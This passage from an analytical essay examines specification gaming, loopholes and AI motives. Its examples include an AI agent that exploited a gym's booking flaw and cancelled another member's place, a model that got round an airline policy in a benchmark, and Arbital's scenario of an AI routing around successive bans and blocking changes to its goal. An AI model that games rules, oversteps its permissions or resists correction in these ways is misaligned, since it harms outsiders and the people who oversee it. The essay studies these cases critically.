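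In the brewery example, *S* and *V* total 1 for the stream and 2 for the contractor. If a regulator permitted anything with a positive total, the manager would choose the stream, which the manager prefers. Requiring *V* to be at least 0 would lead the manager to choose the contractor, which has the higher total. The stricter rule therefore serves the broader aim better, even though it leaves out the brewery's profits. However, if the stream were the only option, this rule would forbid it and lose a total of 1.

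Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that he values. He loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that he barely values, and the agent may then propose another that he values much more. He should be stricter about projects that are very attractive to the agent, because the agent would choose them over a wider range of alternatives.

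We can see how much this matters by applying their formula to a simple case. Suppose the principal cares only about *v*, which is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever *v* is.

| Projects the agent has | Principal's average gain if he permits every *v* of at least 0 | His average gain under the best rule | Share of possible projects that the best rule permits |
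|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.387 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.735 | 24% |

The simple rule permits half of all possible projects. With 10 projects, the agent almost always has several that pass, and picks the one it likes most. The principal gets an average of only 0.5, although the best project available is usually worth much more to him. Under the best rule, the principal also benefits from the agent's wider choice. That rule sets a minimum *v* of about 0.7 for the projects the agent would like most, and only 0 for those it would like least.

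In general, they find that the principal should permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from, and a larger share when the principal cares more about the agent's interests. Both results need technical conditions on how the number of projects varies. They give an exception to the first result, in which the agent usually has no project but occasionally has two. If the agent gains one more project in every case, it will usually have exactly one, and the principal should permit almost any project worth having.

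These results don't show that a cleverer agent always needs tighter limits, because they assume the agent gets its projects without effort. In another version of the model, the agent has to work to find them. Armstrong and Vickers show that the principal may then do better to permit some projects that are bad for him, because the prospect of using them keeps the agent searching. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar trade-off in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where giving an agent more effective control over decisions encourages initiative but takes some control away from the principal.

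A restriction can also encourage people to search for new options. When the manager was free to use the stream, thinking of the greenhouse raised the brewery's profit by only 1, from 5 to 6. If a rule had forbidden using the stream, the same idea would have raised profit by 4, from 2 to 6, so he would have had much more reason to look for it.

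## Telling a third option from a loophole and from a new route to a wrong goal

Suppose the brewery's owner tells the manager to get rid of the waste water as cheaply as he can without piping it into the stream. She wants low bills, but she also wants the people downstream to keep their fishing. The manager might come back with any of these ideas:

- He sells the water to the greenhouse.
- He pipes it into a ditch that drains into the stream a hundred yards further on.
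- He pays the contractor but enters the bills under building repairs, so that waste disposal seems to cost nothing.

The greenhouse is a benign third option because it does what the owner meant as well as what she said, and the neighbours would be happy with it. The ditch is specification gaming because no pipe reaches the stream, but the fish still die. The owner never imagined that the manager could lower the figure by making a false entry. Doing so makes sense only if he really wants a good-looking report, which is a misaligned objective.

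| What the manager finds | Specified objective | Intended objective | Actual objective | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Achieved | Achieved | Agrees with the other two, as far as anyone can tell | None |
| Ditch | Achieved | Missed | To follow the instruction as worded | A better specification |
| False entry | Missed | Missed | To have a good-looking report | A different goal |

An owner who misjudges the case will choose the wrong fix. If she rewrites the instruction to say that no waste water may reach the stream by any route, a manager who follows instructions as worded will give up the ditch. A manager who wants a good-looking report will carry on, and if she starts checking the repairs column, he will use another column. If she mistakes the greenhouse for a loophole and forbids it, the manager will go back to the contractor and the brewery will lose £4,000 a month for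 nothing.

The line between gaming and misalignment isn't sharp. A manager who uses the ditch arguably has the wrong goal too, since he cares about the wording of the instruction and not the fishing. If he cared about what the owner meant, she wouldn't have needed to word the instruction so carefully. But rewriting an instruction is usually much easier than changing what someone cares about, and it may be enough.

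Neither repair helps the neighbours if the owner doesn't care about them. If she would be delighted with the disused shaft, the specified, intended and actual objectives all agree, and the village well is still poisoned. Aligning an agent more closely with its principal protects outsiders only as far as the principal cares about their interests.

### DeepMind's examples

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 post from the AI company DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The group had collected about 60 examples of it.

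In one of them, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, so that its bottom face was on top. If the blocks were the same size, this raised the face about as high as stacking would have, so stacking would have earned little or no extra reward. The researchers could have ruled out flipping by also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to forget because a person asked to stack blocks wouldn't need to be told them.

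Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can be desirable for one purpose and undesirable for another. A new way to score may please someone testing a learning algorithm but not someone who wants a stack of blocks. They compare the flipped block with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished Go experts and proved pivotal in the game. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that helped it win was what they had hoped for. Krakovna and colleagues place the two solutions on a spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones.

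They also expected correct specification to become more important as algorithms improved. A very good algorithm may exploit a small mistake in the specification by finding an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. The poorer algorithm might instead produce something closer to what the designer meant.

A hypothetical traffic system from the same post illustrates this better than the Lego case, which is a poor example because flipping was easier than stacking. The traffic system's designers assume, perhaps without noticing, that its routing software has no security flaws. The assumption does no harm while the system is too weak to find a flaw, but a cleverer system could find one and use it.

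An agent can still exploit loopholes when people, rather than a formula, judge its results. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was learning to grasp an object and held its hand between the object and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded. The judge's opinion served as the specification, and the agent satisfied it without grasping the object.

### The airline's no-changes rule

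A more recent example is harder to classify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its language model Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the model got around a rule in τ2-bench, a test by the company Sierra. In the airline part, the model plays a customer service worker who must follow the airline's policies, and another model plays the customer.

One policy forbids changes to basic economy reservations. The test expected the model to refuse when a customer asked for one, but Opus 4.5 found two ways to give customers what they wanted:

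- It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer preferred, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification".
- It upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights, which the policy allowed for every ticket except basic economy. It could then move the customer back down.

Anthropic says that empathy for customers appeared to drive this behaviour. When a simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. That is weak evidence about its motive, because a model that has learned from human writing would probably write such a phrase anyway. Still, the model looked for loopholes without being told to, and did so in several versions that Anthropic tested.

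The test counted these cases as failures. Anthropic then corrected the airline section's handling of loopholes, along with several other problems in the tasks and grading. On the corrected version, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while the score of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose only from 70% to 77.4%. The original grading had made the two models look equally good. We can't tell how much of the difference was due to loopholes, since Anthropic corrected the other problems at the same time.

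Anthropic described the episode in two ways. In its announcement of the model, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5* on the blog thezvi, Anthropic praised the kind of "creative problem solving" that testers and customers had also reported. It added that finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. In the system card, Anthropic said the model had been helpful but noted a gap between following "the letter versus the spirit of instructions".

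Mowshowitz thinks the model behaved well. He calls what it did "munchkining rather than reward hacking", using a gamers' word for getting the most out of the rules as written. He would expect a human worker who noticed the option to do the same, and says that airline staff have done it for him. He thinks an AI should obey the spirit of a rule if told to, but otherwise an airline that doesn't like the result should fix the rule.

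When Anthropic changed the airline's policy to say that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one, the model stopped using the loopholes. We would expect this if the fault lay in the policy's original wording, since a model determined to help passengers at the airline's expense would have had a reason to keep looking. However, the result also fits a model that wants to help passengers but gives way to a clear instruction. Such a model would behave differently from one that was simply following the policy as written only where the instructions were unclear.

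Fixing every rule is a much bigger job. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who jokes that America has "approximately eleven quadrillion laws" and asks how many such loopholes they contain. People have been able to live with many of these laws because few have had the time or patience to find the loopholes. An AI system that reads every policy closely could find them for anyone who asks.

### The gym waiting list

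A much less appealing case became widely known in August 2026, although the AI Incident Database's *gym members* entry dates it to 30 April. Andrew Bird, who works in AI in Australia, wanted places in gym classes that filled up quickly. He was using Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a person's behalf. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes how the assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system that let it book classes long before booking was supposed to open.

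Later, Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the assistant could move him up. It cancelled the place of the person at the top, which moved Bird to third. He told it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

The accounts differ on what Bird asked the assistant. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to move him up, while The Indian Express reports that he asked whether that was possible. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes a message in which the assistant said it had "tested" a cancellation on the person in first place. If Bird only asked a question, the assistant may have been trying to answer it, and harmed her by running the test on her actual booking. That would be a different mistake from deciding that his place in the queue mattered more than hers, though she would lose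 her place either way.

The story rests mainly on Bird's own account. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* reports that he has deleted his blog post about it without explaining why, and that he declined a BBC interview.

The security firm Aikido has since tested whether it could happen again. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), Aikido built an imitation gym booking system with the same kinds of weakness and ran the same model in OpenClaw ten times. The researchers never told the assistant to exploit a weakness, but it booked beyond the permitted period in nine runs, five of them after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled a fictional member's reservation.

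Ten runs can show that something happens, but they are too few to estimate how often with any precision. At 95% confidence, two cancellations in 10 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Aikido also tested only one version of OpenClaw on one imitation system, and it ran the model without the extra reasoning it can do before acting. The researchers thought this reasoning would probably make the model refuse more often, and they warned against generalising to AI agents as a whole.

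The assistant broke the time limit much more often than it cancelled someone's place. This might mean it gave some weight to other members, or only that the second weakness was harder to find. The number of runs doesn't show which explanation is right.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, treats the original case as an example of specification gaming. The label fits because Bird moved up the list and then tried to undo how it had happened. ASD (2026) recommends that people use AI agents only for low-risk tasks, and that a person review and approve the agents' actions, especially where these may affect other users.

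The gym could also repair its software so that members can cancel only their own places. This would remove the harmful option whatever the assistant's goal, but it wouldn't improve that goal or the specification. It would protect the other members only in that gym, and only from that option.

### Would the author accept it, who pays, and what was the rule for?

In both cases, an AI system got its user something that a rule had blocked. Most people will think the gym case is worse, and three questions help explain why. Would the person who wrote the rule accept the result if they knew about it? Who is worse off because of it? Does the result still serve the rule's purpose?

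Airlines presumably forbid changes to their cheapest tickets so that people who may need to change their plans have a reason to buy dearer ones. Gyms presumably limit advance booking, and keep waiting lists in order, so that members get a fair chance at a limited number of places. If so, the answers look like this:

| What the system did | Would the rule's author accept it? | Who bears the cost? | Does it serve the rule's purpose? |
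|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a ticket and booked another | Probably not, since the test expected a refusal | The airline if it refunds the old ticket, the passenger if it doesn't | Only if the passenger pays for the change |
| Upgraded a ticket and changed the flight | Probably not, for the same reason | The passenger, unless a later downgrade returns the money | Partly, if the passenger goes on paying the higher fare |
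| Booked gym classes months ahead | Probably not | Members who wait for booking to open | No |
| Cancelled another member's place | No | The member who lost it | No |

The upgrade comes closest to a benign third option. A bereaved passenger who pays for a better cabin has bought roughly the flexibility the airline was selling, and on reflection the airline might be content with that. But if the model then moves her back to basic economy and the airline refunds the difference, the plan becomes a loophole, because she gets the flexibility without paying for it.

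The answers to these questions can conflict, so no single question is enough. The brewery owner who doesn't care about the village would accept the shaft, and we find the problem only by asking whom it harms. A fussy rule-maker may also reject something that serves the rule's purpose. A head teacher might forbid food in the library to protect the books, then object to a pupil eating lunch on the steps outside. Asking about the purpose helps here, and also when the rule-maker is no longer there to ask.

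An agent can often ask the author the first question before acting. The airline worker could have told a supervisor that the policy seemed to permit an upgrade followed by a change, and asked whether the airline wanted that. The gym assistant could have told Bird that the only way to move him up was to remove someone else. Asking takes time, so it makes little sense to ask about every decision, but asking is much more worthwhile when the action affects a stranger or can't be undone.

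It is also a bad sign if a plan would stop working once the other people knew about it. The library window would have worked just as well if Follett had announced it to the whole room, but the brewery manager's false entry stops working once the owner knows where to look. The airline loopholes are an intermediate case, because the model worked within policies that the airline could read, but the airline would probably have closed the loopholes if it had noticed them.

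All three questions are about the result, so we learn less from them about the agent's goal. The manager who wants a good-looking report will sell water to the greenhouse if that makes the report look best, and the sale will pass on all three questions.

### One goal through a series of prohibitions

Forbidding a loophole, a designer's natural response to finding one, may not be enough. Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, has names for several reasons why.

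An unforeseen maximum occurs when the option that scores highest on the agent's objective is one the designers never thought of. In the special case called edge instantiation, that option is an extreme that nobody would consider a normal example of what the designers asked for. If the designers forbid it, the agent may switch to the most similar option the ban doesn't cover, which Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy.

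Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* follows one example through all of this. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and make it more capable, and it thinks of giving people heroin. They notice the plan in time and add a penalty. The story then continues as the AI becomes more capable:

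| What the AI now prefers | What the programmers forbid |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Giving people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the official list |
| Inventing a new drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Building a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine doing so |
| Paying people to do it | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
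| Advertising heroin so that people choose to take it | AIs persuading people to use drugs |
| Helping with the garbage again | Nothing, because all seems well |
| Altering people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates | Nothing, because the AI can now prevent them from changing its goal |

Simple arithmetic shows why the bans work so badly. Suppose jokes and chores score 10, cocaine scores 90 and heroin scores 95. A penalty of 100 reduces heroin to −5, but cocaine still scores 90, so the AI switches to cocaine instead of going back to telling jokes.

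More generally, let *U*(*x*) be the AI's score for option *x*, and let *P*(*x*) be −100 if *x* falls under the ban and 0 if it doesn't. The new score is

*U*′(*x*) = *U*(*x*) + *P*(*x*)

For any option outside the ban, *U*′(*x*) = *U*(*x*), so cocaine is as attractive as before. The penalty doesn't change whatever made heroin score so highly, and the nearby options share it.

Heroin was the unforeseen maximum, and the altered brains are an edge instantiation as well, since the people would be intensely happy by the AI's measure but would have lost their friends, work and freedom. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features nobody mentioned to extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes something similar under stricter assumptions.

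The same page gives the example of Bill Hibbard's early proposal to train AI systems to make people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would instead fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. The instruction leaves the size of the faces ambiguous, but the goal favors the smallest possible size, because a system with *M* grams of material can make *M*/*m* faces of *m* grams each.

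Telling the agent to stop when it has done enough may not help either. Bostrom's machine keeps checking its 32 paperclips, and an agent that only has to put four buckets of water in a cauldron might flood the building to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the agent instead accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, it could still flood the building. Whether it does depends on how it searches for plans, and the search itself may favour extreme ones.

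In the seventh row of the table, the AI behaves well again only because it has run out of better options for the moment. Its goal is the same as when it first thought of heroin, but the programmers could easily take the good behavior as proof that their bans had worked.

Arbital lists conditions under which this pattern should recur. The agent must choose actions by their results, or search in some other way that tends to lead it to similar options. It must have more options than the designers can check. Noughts and crosses has so few that they could forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square worked almost exactly like it. The designers must also be unable to define exactly what they want. Nobody needs to forbid a chess program's strange moves, because checkmate is exactly what its designers want.

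Arbital therefore recommends giving powerful agents a list of permitted strategies rather than a list of banned ones. This is safer, but an AI limited to methods its designers had already thought of would never find the equivalent of the window next door, unless the permitted categories were broad enough to include it.

Paul, a commenter on the page, agrees that goals patched in this way look "totally doomed", but he expects reasonable people to abandon such designs rather than keep repairing them. He therefore takes the argument as a reason to avoid one approach and doubts that it predicts what developers will do. The page's author replies that advanced agents probably will choose actions by searching for the best result, including some agents that people designed not to.

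Opus 4.5's behavior gives some support to Paul. Its loopholes look like the start of such a series, since cancelling and rebooking is very close to making a change, but they stopped when Anthropic stated what the policy was for. One simulated airline can't show that this would work for a more capable system with more at stake, but it does show that a single sentence about a policy's purpose can sometimes prevent loopholes that many bans couldn't, at least if the reader understands it.

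### Understanding an intention and sharing it

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader version of this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He grants that designers would easily misspecify a goal if they had to write it as a formula or a very simple instruction, but he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would have such a primitive understanding of what people tell it.

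Thorstad uses an example of Russell's in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of treatments at once. Thorstad gave the same instruction to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it answered no, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. The instruction hadn't mentioned either aim, but GPT-4o had correctly identified them as the purpose of the request.

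Thorstad makes a similar argument about systems that learn the wrong goal in training, as Shah and colleagues' agent did with shields. His example is an agent trained to open chests with keys. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied situations, much as they do in people. A language model could easily explain why hoarding keys was foolish.

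He accepts that some misaligned goals will arise and escape notice. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He disputes the claim that systems will be so badly misaligned that they would permanently take power from humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

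The usual reply is that understanding an intention doesn't require sharing it. A good confidence trickster understands what his victims want and uses that to cheat them. Suppose a landlord's lawyer knows that a rule on notice periods exists to give tenants time to find a new home. She can use that knowledge to help the tenants, or to find the way round the rule that leaves them least time to object. Dung made the same point about an AI that avoids getting caught by predicting what people will call wrong. Arbital bases the same reply on the orthogonality thesis.

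Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is good evidence that the model understood the instruction. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it could act, because the model had only to describe a choice, and the terrible answer was easy to recognise. The gym case suggests why this matters. If someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether it is acceptable to remove a stranger from a waiting list without her consent, it would almost certainly say no. Yet it did so in two of Aikido's runs, when the task was to get a user into a class. Perhaps it knew better but gave the stranger too little weight, or perhaps the question never came up in its reasoning, since Aikido had switched the extra reasoning off. (Tests that measure how often systems behave this way are in "What AI systems do when they can find more options".)

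But Thorstad's objection still has force, because the reply, like the orthogonality thesis, is about what is possible, and he is asking what is likely. His bank robbery example illustrates the difference, since some people who understand why robbery is wrong still commit it, but most don't. We need to know how often the training that gives a system its understanding also gives it the motive, and we can't learn that from thought experiments about tumours or confidence tricksters.

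Even if understanding what people mean doesn't give a system the right motive, it makes better specifications much easier to write. Nobody could have told the Lego arm to do what the researchers meant, because it had no way to interpret the instruction. A language model can interpret such instructions, so a designer can state the purpose of a rule and rely on the model to apply it to cases they haven't discussed, provided the model is disposed to do so.

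Greater capability could also change which kinds of failure remain. Suppose a weak system causes 100 failures, 80 because it misunderstood its instructions and 20 because it had the wrong goal. A more capable version with the same goal misunderstands a tenth as often, so it causes 28 failures, 20 of them from the wrong goal. Clearer wording could have prevented most of the original failures, but it would prevent fewer than a third of the remaining ones. The 20 failures from the wrong goal might also be more harmful than before, because the system would be better at finding ways to achieve that goal.

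## What studies of people show about ability, motive and honesty

A person may treat others well because they want to, or only because they have noticed that doing so is to their own advantage. Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing people who differ in ability or motive, but not both.

### Intelligence and cooperation in repeated games

Evidence that more intelligent people cooperate more would support a narrower version of Sumner's claim about history. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested this by dividing university students into groups with higher and lower intelligence scores, without telling them how the groups were formed. The students played games for money, usually for 45 minutes, with a series of partners from their own group. The whole project, which also included groups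 based on personality, had 792 participants.

The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned the following number of units per round:

| Player's own choice | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| Defect | 50 | 25 |

Defecting always earned more in a single round. But the same two people had a 75% chance of playing another round after each one, so a pairing lasted four rounds on average. Two players who kept cooperating could expect 4 × 48 = 192 units each. A player who defected at once, and whose partner then stopped cooperating, could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 units.

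Cooperating therefore earned 67 units more than defecting with a partner who would cooperate in return, and 13 units less in the first round with a partner who always defected. It was the better choice on average if the chance of meeting the first kind of partner was above 13/80, or about 16%.

Both groups cooperated at similar rates in their first few pairings. According to the working paper that preceded the article, the more intelligent group's cooperation rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. Cooperation also raised the players' own earnings. Proto and colleagues compared the groups after similar amounts of play and estimated that the more intelligent group earned an average of 39.9 units a round and the other group 33.6.

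Kinder motives don't seem to explain the difference. The researchers asked participants whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers. The less intelligent players more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units and put the partnership at risk. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to apply it. The more intelligent players were at least as quick to punish a partner who defected.

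When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, a pairing lasted two rounds on average. Mutual cooperation was then worth only 21 units more, with the same 13 at risk, so cooperating was the better choice only if the chance of a cooperative partner was above 38%. Apart from one unusual session, both groups cooperated at similar, low rates. The paper concludes that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators".

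The groups also behaved alike in the stag hunt, a game where nobody can gain by letting down a partner who cooperates. Both soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. Intelligence made the most difference when players had to give up a small gain now to protect a larger one later.

Motive mattered too, but mainly at the start. Groups that scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round than less agreeable groups. The difference was small by the end, as the less agreeable players learned that cooperation benefited them.

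In sessions that mixed people of different intelligence, cooperation rose among both the more and the less intelligent players, and their earnings converged. This suggests that the more intelligent players weren't exploiting the others. But the players didn't know one another's intelligence scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing the scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners with lower scores. In one version of a game where players prefer different agreements, the more intelligent players tried to force the agreement they preferred.

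These experiments provide little evidence about effects on outsiders, because each game affected only its two players. Suppose two shops in a village agree to keep their prices high. Their owners face much the same choice as the students, since either could gain for a week by undercutting the other and then lose from the price war. More foresight would help the owners keep the agreement, so their customers would continue paying high prices.

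### Concern for the other side in negotiation

Negotiation experiments vary motive more directly. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined 28 studies that compared prosocial negotiators, who care about both sides' results, with egoistic ones, who care only about their own. Prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem-solving and achieved better joint results.

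However, this held only when negotiators were strongly unwilling to give up their own aims, or when the studies didn't establish how unwilling they were, and not when they gave way easily. In the Harvard Library, if Follett had cared about the other reader and hardly minded the north wind, she could have left the window open. Since she did mind the wind, also caring about him would have given her a reason to look for a window in the next room. So whether concern for others helps people find third options seems to depend partly on whether they also have something of their own to protect.

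*Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups* (1999) shows how researchers can create these motives. Students negotiated a joint venture in groups of three. Some were offered individual rewards and others team rewards. Those offered team rewards reached more agreements that served everyone's interests, had fewer deadlocks and trusted one another more.

In that experiment the researchers changed what success meant for the students, not how clever they were, which is much like raising the weight that the brewery manager gives to his neighbours. The result shows that people find different agreements when they are looking for different things. It doesn't show that the students became kinder, because a selfish student would also have had a reason to help the team.

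Good technique can make up for some lack of goodwill. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) studied offers that cover several issues at once. Suppose a builder lets a client choose between paying £20,000 for a job finished in June and £18,000 for one finished in August. She learns from his choice how much he cares about speed, even if he would never have told her directly.

In a meta-analysis, Yao and colleagues found that negotiators who made more of these offers achieved larger joint gains, after allowing for how much information they shared. In a separate study, senior managers with little trust in the other side made such offers more often. This finding shows that people can reach good agreements without first becoming friends, though they may still care about someone they don't trust. They also still needed the other side's consent, as in other integrative bargaining.

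### Creativity, lying and planned harm

Creative people might be more dishonest because they are better at inventing excuses, more used to breaking rules, or more inclined to think their work entitles them to special treatment. *Creativity and unethicality* (Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, 2021), a meta-analysis of 36 studies with 6,783 participants, found a weak positive link, according to *More creative people tend to also be more unethical* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022).

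The link appeared only in studies that measured unethical behaviour objectively, for example with a test that allowed cheating. It didn't appear in studies where people reported their own conduct, perhaps because they were reluctant to admit what they had done. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right because too few studies had examined the possible causes.

An influential 2012 paper by Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely reported that a creative frame of mind made people more dishonest. That finding now calls for more caution. In 2023, *Psychological Science* retracted a later paper on creativity and dishonesty by Gino and Scott Wiltermuth. *The Cheaters Are Out of Order*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, had described problems with data from one of the retracted paper's experiments. In *Clusterfake*, Data Colada says it found evidence of fraud in four of Gino's papers,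 which Harvard also investigated.

Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* reports that a different 2012 paper on dishonesty, whose authors included Gino and Ariely, was retracted over concerns about fabricated data. Both maintain their innocence, according to *Inside an Academic Scandal*. Their 2012 paper on creativity isn't one of the retracted papers described here, but it is a poor basis for a conclusion without independent support. The meta-analysis appeared before the 2023 retraction, so it may have included unreliable results.

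Reis, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, ran a larger test with 450 adults. Participants thought of a number from 1 to 8 and wrote it down. A random number then appeared on the screen, and they earned 50p if they said it matched theirs, though nobody could check whether it did.

The participants then spent about ten minutes on one of three tasks. One group thought of uses for a pen and a bottle, another looked for a word that connected three others, and the third sorted labels by a fixed rule. The first two tasks called for creative thinking. Afterward, everyone played the number game again.

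If everyone had been honest, about 12.5% would have reported a match each time. The researchers' estimates imply that about 26.5% did so before the task and 48% after it. If we assume that everyone with a real match reported it, the share of the others who lied was

(26.5 − 12.5) / 87.5 = 16% before, and (48 − 12.5) / 87.5 = 41% after

Lying rose by a similar amount in all three groups, so there was no good evidence that creative thinking had caused it. People's scores on a separate creativity test didn't predict their lying either. But the study can't rule out a moderate effect. At 95% confidence, the creative tasks could have multiplied the odds of claiming a match by anything from about 0.6 to 2, compared with the sorting task.

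Saying "yes" to a false match also takes no imagination. The experiment tested whether creative thinking makes people more willing to lie, not whether it makes them better at harming others once they want to. The second question is about malevolent creativity, such as the employee's plan to sabotage his rival without being traced. Reis and colleagues observe that criminals can be very inventive when they plan robberies, because creativity helps them carry out an intention they already have.

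A study of workplaces found that creative people misbehaved more only if they had a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves. This roughly fits the neutral view, because the same ability went with different behaviour depending on what people valued. The finding was a correlation, however, so something else about those employees or their jobs may have produced it.

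### Whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral

People may also judge an agent's motives from its ability. Myers and Everett (2026) investigated this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. They preregistered the studies, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. Participants read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI and, in some studies, about a man called Tom.

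One study with 362 people described OmegaAI or Tom as having very low intelligence, and then as becoming extremely intelligent after a scientific breakthrough. It told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. They rated the agent before and after the change on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Average change for Tom | Average change for OmegaAI |
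|---|---|---|
| Understanding of morality | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Motivation to act morally | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Participants reasonably expected a more intelligent agent to understand moral rules better. They also expected it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, although nothing in the definition of intelligence implied this. The increase in expected moral motivation was large for OmegaAI (1.07 standard deviations) and moderate for Tom (0.56). The small change in Tom's expected trustworthiness could easily have been due to chance.

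The results for danger varied between studies. In the final study, 365 people rated how much they thought the breakthrough would change each quality. They expected greater intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations may be compatible, since we can trust a surgeon more than a first-aider and still recognise that the surgeon could do more damage.

Myers and Everett recruited mainly British participants and asked them about imaginary agents, so we don't know whether people would trust a real system the same way. Some participants may also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make it behave well. The questions about moral motivation included one about being unbiased and impartial, which may depend partly on skill.

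These studies measure what people believe, so they can't show whether intelligent machines will be moral. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If the public credits intelligence instead, it may stop demanding that training.

### How far the human evidence applies to other agents

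Of these experiments, the repeated games best support the view that foresight makes agents kinder. More intelligent people were better at sustaining cooperation that benefited both sides. But their advantage appeared when a partner could punish them and they were likely to meet again, conditions under which the argument from gains from trade is also strongest. The advantage largely disappeared when the future mattered less.

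The negotiation results favour the neutral view, because people reached different agreements when their motives changed. The finding about moral identity also favours it, though less strongly. The weak and mixed results on creativity and lying are consistent with neutrality, since it doesn't imply that inventive people will be worse than others. None of the experiments tested whether greater ability leads people to revise their ends.

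People are a poor guide to agents without human motives. In the number game, 59% of those who could have earned 50p by lying stayed honest even the second time. An agent whose only objective was the money would have lied every time. Most of the honest participants presumably cared about something else, such as fairness or self-respect, though a few may have doubted that the game was anonymous. A machine might lack those motives, or it might have learned them from people. It might also lack the greed that led the others to lie.

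The students in the repeated games also had equal power, whatever their intelligence scores. Suppose one player could defect while the partner had to keep cooperating. Over four rounds, defecting would earn that player 4 × 50 = 200 units instead of 192, while the partner's earnings would fall from 192 to 48. Looking further ahead would give the player no selfish reason to cooperate, because each extra round would add 2 units to the gain from defecting.

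## What AI systems do when they can find more options

Researchers can train an AI model to reason at greater length, then give the original and retrained versions the same chance to cheat, a comparison they can't make with people. If getting better at finding options makes agents kinder, the better reasoner should cheat less. If it is neutral, the result should depend on what else the model learned in training.

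### Before and after reasoning training

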